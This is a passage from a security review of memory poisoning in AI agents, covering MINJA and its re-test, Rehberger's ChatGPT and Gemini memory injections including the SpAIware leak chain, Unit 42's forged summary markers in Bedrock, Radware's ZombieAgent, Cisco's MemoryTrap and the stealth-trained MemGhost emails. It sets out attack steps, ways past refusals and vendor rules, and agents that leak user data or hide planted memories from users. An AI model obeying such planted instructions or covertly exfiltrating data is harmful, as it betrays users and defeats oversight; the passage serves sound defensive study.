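Later accounts change other details too. Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, applies the 95% figure to production agents, but MINJA's targets were research agents. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* attributes MINJA's results to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, which are the models from a January 2026 re-test that got very different numbers.

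The swaps also differ in how easily a victim would notice them. A clinician who receives another patient's lab value may have no reason to doubt it. On MMLU, the attack moves the answer four letters along the alphabet, so a question with options A to D gets an answer such as F. In one Webshop record, the agent buys floss picks when asked for a child's toothbrush. These results show that the agent imitates a poisoned record, but they are weaker evidence of how often the attack would go unnoticed.

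Normal performance hardly changed on the hospital and shopping tasks, but it fell by ten points on MMLU, or nine questions out of 90. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of genuine examples, since an average of about 1.8 of the five recalled records were poisoned. Recalling eight records instead of five reduced the drop to 4.4 points, which supports their explanation. However, the paper lists identical changes for GPT-4 and GPT-4o on all nine pairs, so one row may be a copying error.

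### Which parts of the attack matter

Progressive shortening matters less to attack success than its prominence in the method suggests. On eICU, with three of the nine pairs, the insertion rate was 93.3% with full shortening, 80.0% with fewer steps and 75.6% with none. Attack success was 87.8% with either full shortening or fewer steps and 82.2% with none, a difference of five successful attacks in 90 test requests. Shortening may matter more where requests are short and similar, as in MIMIC-III, but Dong and colleagues ran this comparison only on eICU.

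The choice of embedding model mattered little, and the attack worked with all six tested on EHRAgent. It also worked with DeepSeek-R1, a newer reasoning model, reaching an insertion rate of 100% and an attack success rate above 90% on the question-answering agent.

Poisoned records from different attackers can interfere with each other. When one attacker had already poisoned a store, a second attacker's success rate fell from 50.0% to 30.0% on MIMIC-III and from 86.7% to 70.0% on eICU. Dong and colleagues think the first attacker's records took up places among the recalled examples. These figures come from one pair per dataset, with 30 test requests each.

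The number of harmless queries had the largest effect, but only on one dataset. The researchers varied it from 25 to 100, again with three pairs:

| Harmless queries | MIMIC-III | eICU | Webshop, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% | 97.8% |

The cells show attack success. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in MIMIC-III are so short and alike that a question about one patient resembles the same question about another. A harmless record about the wrong patient can then outrank a poisoned one. On the other two datasets, the victim term probably distinguishes requests more clearly.

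The paper is less thorough on defences. Dong and colleagues argue that moderation tools such as Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, will miss the attack because a note about moved records sounds harmless. They found that a language model prompted to detect specific attacks didn't generalise to others, while a general prompt flagged too many genuine records. Their plot of the embeddings illustrates how hard it is to separate poisoned records from normal ones, which is a problem for filters that look for unusual embeddings. Checking the hospital database to see whether A's data has moved to B is simpler and might still work.

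### Three assumptions behind the results

The first assumption is that users share a store. In the paper's checklist, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the attack works on an isolated store only if the attacker can impersonate its owner. A shared store is plausible in a hospital, where one clinician's solved query may help another. But the users there are staff who already have access to patient data, so "any user" means a much smaller group than it would for a public chatbot.

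The second assumption in the paper's threat model is that the user's feedback after each task determines whether the record enters the store. An attacker can therefore approve the bad results of their own queries. Dong and colleagues defend this design by noting that Waymo and ChatGPT collect user feedback to improve their products. This is weak support, since a company can collect feedback without showing one customer's records to another customer's agent.

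In the experiments, RAP stored only tasks completed correctly, while EHRAgent and the question-answering agent stored everything because their users couldn't judge the results. A store with no approval step is even easier to poison, and it would also save the victim's misdirected answer as another example of the same mistake. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* describes this as a feedback loop in which an agent saves harmful actions as successes because nobody penalised them. MINJA's tests began right after the attack queries, so they don't show whether the loop would strengthen the attack over time.

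All three agents also save the request and reasoning unchanged, which helps the attacker, since MINJA did poorly against the selective memory systems in the MemPoison tests.

The third assumption, that the store holds few competing genuine records, probably affects the numbers most. EHRAgent started with four records, and the other two agents started with none. The harmless queries never mentioned the victim term, so nearly every record about the victim came from the attacker. These records were numerous because the agent also stores the intermediate versions of each attack query. On MIMIC-III, 15 attack queries with five versions each could leave 75 poisoned records, compared with 54 genuine ones. A hospital agent in use for a year would hold many more genuine records, at least for patients whom staff often ask about.

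### The re-test on health records

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues examined this third assumption in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). They used a health-record agent, one pair of patients and one test question about the length of a patient's last stay in intensive care. They wrote 50 variants of the attacker's note and tried them on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

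In the baseline, the store started empty and the attacker sent two queries. The researchers then added six genuine records, two of which were correct answers to other questions about the victim. Finally, they raised the number of attack queries to four and varied how many records the agent retrieved.

| Genuine records | Attack queries | Records recalled | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama |
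|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Six genuine records cut the attack's success rate from more than half of attempts to almost none. Doubling the number of attack queries didn't help the attacker, but having the agent recall more records did. This fits Dash and colleagues' finding that agents are easier to exploit when they write and retrieve memory more aggressively.

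Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also report an "injection success rate", which seems to measure retrieval rather than insertion, because they explain its changes by whether the poisoned records reached the context. For GPT-4o-mini the rate was 100% with an empty store, about 26% with six genuine records and 100% again when the agent recalled ten records. If it does measure retrieval, the agent followed the poisoned records in about a quarter of the cases where it recalled them among three records, in 38% of cases when it recalled ten, and in 62% when there were no genuine records to recall. The genuine records would then have helped in two ways, by displacing the poisoned ones and by giving the model correct examples to copy.

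If the researchers reset the store before each attack in the ten-record experiment, it held six genuine and four poisoned records, and the agent recalled all ten. The 38% would then measure how often the model follows the attacker when it sees the whole store, and would be weaker evidence about retrieval than it appears.

The re-test has serious weaknesses as a test of MINJA, the biggest being that its attack queries never got as short as MINJA's. In the paper's example, the second query still contains most of the note, including the other patient's ID, and even the four-query version has a note in every query. The store therefore never contained the kind of record MINJA ultimately plants, an ordinary question with diverted reasoning.

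The agent's search method made this worse. It ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so every extra character in the note counted against the poisoned record. The researchers say the extra queries failed because genuine questions that mention only the victim were closer by this measure to the test question than poisoned ones that also mention the target. MINJA removes the note to prevent this, and the agents in the original experiments ranked records by embeddings.

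The number of trials is also unclear. Fifty attempts can only give multiples of 2%, so rates such as 6.67% and 52.94% must have other denominators. The 99.95% injection rate the paper gives for Llama would require roughly 2,000 attempts. The researchers say they used MIMIC-III, but the patient IDs are in eICU's format. The models were also weaker than GPT-4, which could make them either easier to mislead or worse at following the attacker's example.

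Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard against real healthcare systems, which hold millions of records. Their experiment doesn't support extrapolating from six records to millions, and the total may matter less than the number of records about the victim. Two of the six were about the victim, and those were most likely to outrank the attacker's. An attacker could pick a newly admitted patient about whom the store holds nothing.

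MINJA's own ablation is better evidence because it used the complete attack. Success on MIMIC-III fell by more than half as harmless queries increased from 25 to 100, even though none of them mentioned the victim. Success on eICU and Webshop hardly changed. Together, the two papers are consistent with MINJA's main claim that an ordinary user can poison a shared store through queries. The 76.8% figure applies to small stores with almost no genuine records about the victim, and should not be expected for an agent with a long history.

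### Two defences from the re-test

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also propose two defences. The first screens each request for suspicious phrases and each answer for dangerous code, with a language model as a further check. The second, memory sanitisation, gives every candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1. The score depends on whether the code is safe and relevant, whether the answer is correct and whether the text redirects one patient's ID to another. Records that score below a threshold are not saved. The scores of saved records fall as they age, and the agent ignores records whose scores drop too low.

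The paper reports results only for memory sanitisation, from a run of 101 poisoned queries on each of two models. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate records reached the sanitisation step, which rejected all of them. This blocked any poisoned records but left the agent with effectively no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. All 82 had the maximum trust score of 1.0, so filtering at retrieval with a threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them.

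The score depends heavily on a language model's assessment, and the Gemini model gave confident assessments of well-phrased falsehoods. The score also depends partly on comparing answers with the dataset's correct ones, which an agent in real use wouldn't have. Reducing trust with age also penalizes accurate records, because an old record of a correct procedure loses trust just as fast as a poisoned one. The researchers suggest checking any claimed redirection against a database that the agent can't change. That would catch the bridging step in their example without relying on a model's judgment of how trustworthy the text sounds.

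Such a check works on MINJA because each finished record contains a specific false claim. Later attacks try to avoid including such a claim. *MemIncept* describes a search for a set of harmless-looking queries that push the agent towards the attacker's goal only when combined. The EvoBreak attack in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) likewise spreads the harm over several tasks and the experiences the agent saves from them, each of which is benign when evaluated separately. Scoring records one at a time would therefore give no good reason to reject any of them.

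## False memories planted in chat assistants

MINJA requires a memory store that several people share. A chat assistant's memory usually belongs to one user, so an outsider has to reach it through something that user opens, such as a document or a web page. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed in 2024 that an attacker can plant memories in ChatGPT this way. He and other researchers have since planted memories in products from Google and Amazon, and in ChatGPT again.

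In these demonstrations, unlike the experiments on research agents, a researcher gets the attack to work on a commercial product, records it and reports it to the vendor. This proves the attack is possible in that product, but it doesn't show how often the attack works. Measuring that requires running many trials and counting the failures.

### How ChatGPT saved a memory

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a user could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details on its own, such as the fact that the user owns a coffee shop. Deleting a chat did not delete the memories that came from it. In September 2024, OpenAI extended the feature to all free users and most paying ones.

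ChatGPT saved memories through a tool named "bio". Simon Willison quoted the tool's description from ChatGPT's system prompt in his post *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. The model addressed a message to the tool containing the text to save, and the program then put that text into the system prompt of every later conversation.

Like the Hermes agent, ChatGPT loaded its memory without searching it, so a planted memory didn't need a trigger or a well-placed embedding. The attacker only had to get the model to call the memory tool and then act on what it had saved.

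### Documents, images and web pages

Rehberger published his first attacks in May 2024 in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He tried three ways of getting hostile text into a chat.

ChatGPT had just become able to open files from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive. Rehberger wrote a Google document with a list of things to remember and referred to it in a conversation. ChatGPT saved each item as a separate memory and used those memories in a new conversation. He could also make it delete all its memories. The first version he got working used an uploaded image instead.

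Planting a memory through browsing was harder, because ChatGPT fetched Rehberger's web page but refused to call the memory tool. He first suspected a real security control, such as a rule in the program that disables tools after the model reads a web page, but further tests ruled that out. When he combined the memory request with a request for a picture, ChatGPT saved the memory at least two or three times. Delaying the instruction until a later message from the user also worked a few times, though he called this flaky. He concluded that the protection probably consisted only of a model's judgement, which different wording could change.

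He soon found better wording, and in Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT* he described web pages that added or deleted memories. He informally estimated that they worked "close to 100%" of the time, but gave no count of attempts. One page sometimes failed if the account already held memories, so he wrote another that was more reliable in that case. Testing on a fresh account can therefore make an attack look easier than it is, much as MINJA's nearly empty stores did.

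Rehberger explains that the system prompt, the saved memories, the user's messages and the text of a web page all lie within one trust boundary. The model reads them as one long text, and the program gives it the same tools no matter which part prompted it to use them.

When an attack planted a false memory, ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" above its reply, and users could click the notice to see what it had saved. In the demonstrations, this notice was the main sign of the attack.

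### Why OpenAI called it a model safety issue

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue", meaning it did not consider the behaviour a security vulnerability. Rehberger wrote that he would like to understand the reasoning. The rules of OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, give at least a general reason.

OpenAI says model safety issues don't suit a bug bounty because they often take substantial research to address and are not separate, directly fixable bugs. The bounty's rules exclude issues that concern only a model's inputs and outputs, unless they also have a directly verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. OpenAI asks researchers to report excluded issues through a different form so that its own researchers can use the reports to improve the model.

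This position is defensible because language models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from instructions in a document, and nobody has fixed this. The classification didn't mean that OpenAI regarded the behaviour as harmless. The company let users inspect and delete memories, switch memory off, or open a temporary chat that didn't use it.

Rehberger replied that a false memory damages the integrity of a user's stored data and affects every later conversation, which is a security problem by any ordinary definition. His recommended fixes didn't require a better model. The program could stop calling tools automatically once a chat contains outside text, ask the user before deleting all memories, and limit how many it saves at once (he had planted dozens in one go). OpenAI already had a similar safeguard for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up. A developer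 could mark an action as consequential, and ChatGPT would then ask the user before taking it.

He is right about the program's permissions, even if there is no simple way to stop the model from being fooled. A strict ban would get in the way of people who ask an assistant to read a document and remember the main points. Asking them to confirm would add one click.

OpenAI has since changed its position, opening a second programme in March 2026 for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. The programme accepts reports of third-party text that hijacks a user's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive data, if the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). A planted memory that makes the assistant leak data would seem to qualify. A memory that is merely false would qualify only if OpenAI regards saving it as a harmful action.

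### A memory that stopped ChatGPT from answering

Rehberger kept publishing examples to show that the problem was a security problem. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* describes a document that caused ChatGPT to save a false user preference for having every question answered with a maintenance notice. ChatGPT then answered everything with that notice, including questions in new chats.

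Security researchers use the term "denial of service" for an attack that makes a service unusable. This one persisted because the program loaded the false preference into each new chat, so starting over didn't help. The user had to delete the entry in the memory settings or turn memory off.

A user who knows where to look can recover in a minute, but a maintenance notice gives them a reason to wait instead. The attack is still crude, because the user is bound to notice that the assistant has stopped answering. An attacker who wanted to use the memory for longer would have to leave the assistant working normally.

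### SpAIware

Rehberger disclosed such an attack at a conference on 20 September 2024. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* combines the memory tool with an older way of getting data out of ChatGPT. To display an image from the web, a chat app sends the image's full address to the server that hosts it. If an attacker can get the model to write part of the conversation into that address, the server receives the text.

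The complete chain ran as follows:

1. The user asked ChatGPT about a web page or document that contained the attacker's instructions.
2. The model called the memory tool and saved an instruction to send the contents of chats to the attacker's server.
3. The chat ended, and the text of the page disappeared along with the context window.
4. The user opened a new chat, and the program copied the saved instruction into the system prompt.
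5. The model followed it by adding an image to its answers, with the conversation in the image's address.
6. The ChatGPT app for macOS requested the image, and the attacker's server recorded the text. The image itself could be invisible.

The attacker had to carry out the first two steps only once, and the last three repeated in every chat the user started. The only software that had to run on the user's computer was ChatGPT's own app, which handled the image as it normally would.

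*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) tries to prove mathematically which agent designs are secure, and it includes this case. In its version, each new session empties the model's context and then loads the memory, which the model treats as untrusted text, like any web page. The session therefore begins with the planted instruction in the context and permission to display images, which together are enough to cause the leak. Emptying the context does not improve security if the program immediately refills it from a store the attacker has written to.

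### What OpenAI fixed in September 2024

OpenAI had known about leaks through images since April 2023, when Rehberger first reported them. In December 2023 it introduced a check that uses an OpenAI service to determine whether an address is safe before the app displays the image or link. But each app had to make the check itself, and at first only the web version did. The iOS app remained vulnerable, and the new macOS and Android apps came out with the same flaw.

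Rehberger reported the full chain in June 2024. His web page stopped working in July, but he found another version that worked. In September OpenAI closed the leak in version 1.2024.247 of the app. The Hacker News also described the fix as closing the leak.

Rehberger wrote that even after the fix, a website or document could still store arbitrary memories through the memory tool. The updated app protected users against the leak in SpAIware, but not against false facts or the maintenance notice. Even the protection against leaks was partial, since he and another researcher had already described ways to get small amounts of information past the address check.

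OpenAI had understandable reasons to fix the leak first. User data reaching a stranger's server is the kind of directly verifiable harm that its bounty rules require, and an address check is an ordinary software fix. The check also protects against one-off injections, which can leak data the same way without changing memory. But if attackers can still write to memory, they may be able to use it again as soon as someone finds another way to send data out.

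An alternative is to block memory writes once the model has read untrusted text, so that the memory is still trustworthy when later sessions load it. The formal analysis can't show whether this would be enough, because its model of SpAIware doesn't track what the memory contains.

A second group, the security company Tenable, later confirmed that outside text could still get into ChatGPT's memory. Its 2025 advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, describes how researchers planted memories that could leak a user's other memories. ChatGPT by then read web pages with a separate model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. The researchers put their text where anyone can post, such as the comments under a news article, so an attacker didn't need a website. Tenable listed the problem as unpatched when it published the advisory.

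### A delayed memory write in Gemini

Google's Gemini had a stricter rule than ChatGPT. It generally did not use sensitive tools while processing outside content, and this seemed to include the memory tool, which was then available only to Gemini Advanced subscribers. Rehberger got around this rule in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, which OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) dates to 11 February 2025.

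The attack began when the user uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini to summarise it. Hidden instructions in the document caused Gemini to include in its summary a request to save certain facts if the user replied with one of a few common words. The summary ended by offering more information about Einstein. A user who accepted or declined the offer was likely to use one of those words, and Gemini then called the memory tool as if the user had asked it to.

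Gemini saved a false nickname, a false age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat. It used the planted memory when Rehberger asked about his age.

Rehberger calls the technique delayed tool invocation. It works because the model reads the outside text in one turn of the conversation and calls the tool in a later one. A protection that applies only while the model handles a document no longer applies when the user replies, but the attacker's text is still in the context window. Rehberger had found the weakness in November 2023 while testing the same assistant, then called Bard, and described it in *Google Gemini: Planting Instructions For Delayed Automatic Tool Invocation* on Embrace The Red. The payload in Dash and colleagues' tests that waits for a word of agreement uses this technique.

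Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024. Google rated it an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact, and left open whether the product team would change anything. Rehberger reports no fix in his post.

The low likelihood rating is reasonable for this version of the attack. The user has to upload a hostile document and then continue the same chat, and an attentive user would see the request to save something in the summary. Gemini also displays a notice with a link to the saved information whenever it uses the memory tool. Rehberger compares the attack to phishing. He disputes the impact rating because a false memory can distort the answers a user later receives, even if few users are affected. He adds that longer answers will make such a request harder to spot.

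He proposes requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive tool call from the moment untrusted text enters the chat, not just during the turn in which it arrives. That would stop the delay from working, provided users read what they confirm.

### Session summaries in Amazon Bedrock Agents

In ChatGPT and Gemini, the model has to decide to call a memory tool before it can save anything. Other agents automatically save something from every session. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked an agent of this kind in *When AI Remembers Too Much* (9 October 2025).

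The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service companies use to make their own agents. The assistant ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model and could book trips, cancel them and read websites. When a session ends on this service, a language model summarises it, and the program adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. A developer can keep these memories for up to 365 days.

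The attack started with a web page about national parks and their nearest airports. The victim gave the assistant the page's address, and the assistant read the page and answered the victim's question normally. The page also contained text that human visitors could not see. This text was written for the model that would summarise the conversation afterwards, and was unrelated to the live conversation.

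Amazon's standard instructions for the summary enclose the conversation between a start marker and an end marker. The attacker could write only the web content the agent read, which appears in the conversation as the result of a tool call. The hidden text in that content included a forged end marker, so that what followed looked like instructions to the summarising model rather than part of the conversation. Next came a forged start marker and an invented exchange that repeated the attacker's instruction. The model included the instruction in its summary under a made-up topic, next to the user's real travel plans.

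Amazon's template may have made this attack easier. It instructs the model never to forget any detail of the conversation, but doesn't instruct it to ignore instructions that come from a web page. Dash and colleagues criticised other agents' compaction prompts for the same omission.

In the scenario, the victim returned several days later and booked a flight. The assistant made the booking and, without telling the victim, sent the details to the attacker. It wrote them into a web address and opened that address with its tool for reading websites. Unit 42 describes the attack as stealing the user's conversation history, but in the recorded example the stolen data are the details of one booking.

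The attack doesn't use a memory tool, so blocking one would not have prevented it. The developer would have to keep web content out of the summary, or check the summary before saving it.

Unit 42 says this is not a vulnerability in Bedrock, and reports no change to the service. It ran the attack with Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's filter for hostile content, switched off. Amazon welcomed the research but told Unit 42 that turning on Guardrails with its policy against prompt attacks easily prevents the attack. Unit 42 agrees that this filter and an optional check on incoming requests can stop the specific attack, but its article includes no test with either in place.

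The demonstration therefore tested Amazon's standard memory process with little protection around it. The attack would matter most to developers who enable memory and web access but leave the filter off, and nobody has published how many do. Each user also had a separate memory, so the attack affected only the person who opened the page. Unit 42's employer sells products that detect such attacks, and the article recommends them, so the company has an interest in presenting the risk as serious.

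### ZombieAgent

When Radware, another security company, examined ChatGPT in 2025, OpenAI had already added the kind of rules Rehberger had asked for. ChatGPT could no longer use memory in a chat where it had used connectors, its links to services such as Gmail. It would not open an attacker's web address that came from memory. It also would not add data to an address that someone had given it, which prevented attackers from getting it to write stolen text into a link.

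Radware's *ZombieAgent* gets around all three. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates it to 8 January 2026. The user shared a file with ChatGPT, and instructions in the file led ChatGPT to save two rules. One was to open a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message. The other was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

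The restriction on connectors stopped ChatGPT from using memory after reading an email, but not from reading its memory first and then opening the email. The email supplied a separate web address for every letter and digit, so ChatGPT could spell out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses in order, without changing any of them. Because the addresses were in the email, the memory contained nothing that the rule about addresses would catch.

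In later chats, ChatGPT read its memory and carried out the attacker's task before answering the user. Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT then gave harmful advice. Unlike the leak, that attack doesn't need data to leave the system, so the restrictions on web addresses would not stop it.

Keeping the instructions in an email, outside the memory, may also let the attacker change the task later. If ChatGPT looks for the email by its subject each time, the attacker could send a new one with the same subject instead of writing to memory again. Rehberger had already pointed out that SpAIware's design could in principle let an attacker send new instructions.

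To plant a memory in the ZombieAgent attack, the attacker had to get the user to share a file. Infosecurity Magazine's headline calls ZombieAgent a "zero-click" attack, meaning that the victim doesn't have to open anything, but that term describes a different attack in the ZombieAgent report, a one-off injection in which ChatGPT reads a hostile email while doing another task in Gmail.

Radware reported its findings on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's bounty programme. Three days later it sent an improved version and claimed a 100% success rate, but it didn't report how many attempts it made or which of the attacks it counted. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack the next day, which is better evidence that it worked. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December. Neither Radware nor Infosecurity Magazine describes the fix, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI stopped shared files from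 writing memories or only blocked the new method of sending data out.

OpenAI's changes between 2023 and 2025 mostly restricted how data could leave:

| When | Change to ChatGPT | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Web app checks addresses before displaying images and links | Leaks |
| By May 2024 | Model is less willing to save memories while browsing | Memory writes |
| September 2024 | macOS app blocks the leak through images | Leaks |
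| Before ZombieAgent | ChatGPT no longer adds data to an address it was given | Leaks |
| Before ZombieAgent | ChatGPT no longer opens an attacker's address found in memory | Leaks |
| Before ZombieAgent | No use of memory after connectors in the same chat | Memory writes and reads |
| December 2025 | Fix for ZombieAgent | Not published |

The connector rule is the most interesting of these because it didn't require the model to recognise an attack. It shows that at least part of what OpenAI had classed as a model safety issue had an ordinary software remedy. The rule failed because it didn't cover shared files and applied to only one order of events.

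### Deleting a planted memory in 2026

In 2024, Rehberger advised users to look through their list of memories and delete anything suspicious. That was enough when the list held everything ChatGPT remembered. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT also draw on all of a user's past chats. By October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, its sources could also include files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. A newer version of memory keeps a continually updated summary, and the separate list of saved items is now the "legacy" option.

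OpenAI has added a list of sources that can appear under an answer, which may let a user trace a strange reply to the chat or email behind it. But the company warns that the list may not include everything that shaped the answer. It also warns that the memory summary can leave out details, so a user could read the whole summary and miss a planted item.

Deletion also takes more steps. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first appeared, and any copy in the summary, other chats, files or connected apps. Telling ChatGPT not to mention something again leaves the source in place. Temporary chats still don't save memories, but users now choose at the start whether such a chat can read existing ones. Someone trying to avoid a planted memory has to select the unpersonalised option.

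Rehberger's and Radware's attacks all planted items through ChatGPT's memory tool. They don't show whether a hostile document in an old chat could influence new chats without a saved item, and so perhaps without a "Memory updated" notice. The new design makes this worth testing, especially since companies have begun planting recommendations for their own products in assistants' memories.

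## Poisoned notes in coding and personal agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code and personal agents such as OpenClaw keep much of their memory in text files on the user's computer. Users can open and correct these files, which is harder with a vendor's database, but the agent and any program that runs under the user's account can also edit them.

### Files that load in every session

Claude Code loads users' instructions from CLAUDE.md files in every session, along with the model's own notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes.

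*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in OpenClaw. Separate files hold the agent's instructions, its persona, facts about the user and long-term notes, and dated files hold a log of events. The agent loads some of these files every time and has to search the others.

A file that is always loaded is always recalled, so retrieval is no longer an obstacle:

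P(success) = P(inserted) × P(used, given inserted)

As with ChatGPT's saved memories, the planted text needs no trigger. It only has to be in the part of the file that loads.

Anthropic says that Claude treats both kinds of file as context, "not enforced configuration". Claude may therefore ignore a planted note, but it may also ignore a user's written rule against following such notes. Anthropic advises users who want to block an action to use a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point.

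### MemoryTrap and a package installation

Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco reached Claude Code's memory through a software package. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post for a non-profit that publishes security guidance, a Cisco researcher calls the attack MemoryTrap. It works as follows:

1. The user asks Claude Code to set up a repository, a project folder copied from someone else. Claude notices that packages are missing and offers to install them with npm, a package manager.
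2. The user approves the installation and accepts a dialog about trusting the project.
3. During the installation, npm runs a setup script from the attacker. Many honest packages include such scripts, and attackers have long abused them.
4. The script overwrites the memory file of every project on the computer. It also changes Claude Code's global settings so that a hook adds the attacker's text to the context before every prompt.
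5. Finally, the script edits the user's command-line settings so that auto memory comes back on at each launch, even if the user had turned it off.

Habler and Chang first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude complied each time. They then planted false security rules and asked where to store an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an online service. The poisoned agent recommended a source file in the shared repository, argued against the safer options and offered to create the files, all without giving a warning. Cisco reports no success rate for these demonstrations.

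The script wrote to the files directly, so the attack didn't depend on the model saving anything. The user had agreed to install packages, not to change the agent's memory. An attacker who can run code under the user's account could also steal the API key without touching that memory. But poisoning it plants text that outlasts the project it came from, and the user sees bad advice that appears to come from a trusted assistant.

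In the version Cisco tested, the memory files loaded into the system prompt, which gave them high authority. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code 2.1.50. By April 2026, Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* described the attack as disclosed and fixed. But Claude Code still loads the notes in every session, so a poisoned note can still reach the model, though with less authority. Cisco describes no change to hooks, which can add text to the context without using memory. A user cleaning up after this attack would have to check the hook and command-line settings as well as the notes.

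Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including scripts that run under it, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. This position is normal in computer security, since a program with the user's full permissions can change almost any of the user's files. It is less convincing here because Claude suggested the installation, and someone who lets an agent set up a project probably expects it to notice a suspicious package.

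In the Help Net Security interview, Habler warns that a poisoned memory can spread to other users and to subagents, which carry out parts of a task. That could happen where agents share memory, but Cisco's demonstrations show the attack only on one user's machine.

### MemGhost and a single email

In MemGhost, the attack in Zhang and colleagues' paper, the attacker sends one email to someone whose agent can read their inbox and edit its own memory, both ordinary permissions for a personal agent. The user doesn't have to approve anything. The agent may read the email because the user asked for a summary of new messages (foreground mode) or because it checks the inbox on a schedule (background mode), in which case the user may not see any reply.

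The attacker can't observe the victim's agent, so the email has to work the first time. Zhang and colleagues solve this by practising on a simulated agent. One language model writes emails meant to plant a given false memory, and a second scores the results and explains what went wrong. A small model, Qwen-4B, then learns to write such emails by training on the successful ones. Reinforcement learning improves it further by rewarding emails that work across different agent models, prompts and modes.

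The reward for an email is:

R = R_inj × (R_stl + λ)

R_inj measures how well the agent saved the false memory, and R_stl measures how little its reply revealed about the change. The small constant λ gives some credit to an early attempt that changes the memory but also announces the change. R_inj is the judge's score multiplied by a factor μ, which is 1 if the memory went into a file that loads in every session and 0.2 if it went into one that the agent has to search. Training therefore pushes the attack towards the first kind of file.

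The tests used 56 false facts and preferences that were not in MemGhost's training data. In each case, the agent processed an inbox of mostly harmless emails, then answered a related question in a new session. The table gives percentages of all 56 cases. "Hidden" means the agent's reply didn't reveal the attempt, and "full success" means the agent saved the memory, kept it hidden and later acted on it.

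| Model | Background: saved | Background: full success | Foreground: saved | Foreground: hidden | Foreground: full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4 | 87.5 | 94.6 | 82.1 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 48.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 80.4 | 71.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4 | 91.1 | 89.3 | 96.4 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4 | 75.0 | 96.4 | 51.8 | 42.9 |
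| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6 | 78.6 | 98.2 | 21.4 | 21.4 |

GPT-5.4 ran in OpenClaw. The Claude models ran in an agent that the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, a developer toolkit, so the results don't directly measure Claude Code.

The training made a large difference. Five handwritten emails containing requests to save the memory silently never worked on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest model to poison, and its replies also gave users the most useful warning. In background mode, it did not save the memory in 15 cases, and judging by the figures, its reply revealed the attempt in at least 14 of them.

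MiniMax-M2.5 saved nearly everything but often exposed the attack because its private reasoning leaked into its replies. Zhang and colleagues point out that the quiet work and brief replies users tend to prefer also make the attack harder to notice.

Users can make the attack less likely to succeed fully by asking the agent to report what it checked and did. In foreground mode, this request cut the full success rate from 75.0% to 1.8% on OpenClaw and from 48.2% to 23.2% on Sonnet 4.6. But OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases and acted on it later in 48.2%, so the user would have to read the report and delete the entry, and in background mode there may be nobody to read it.

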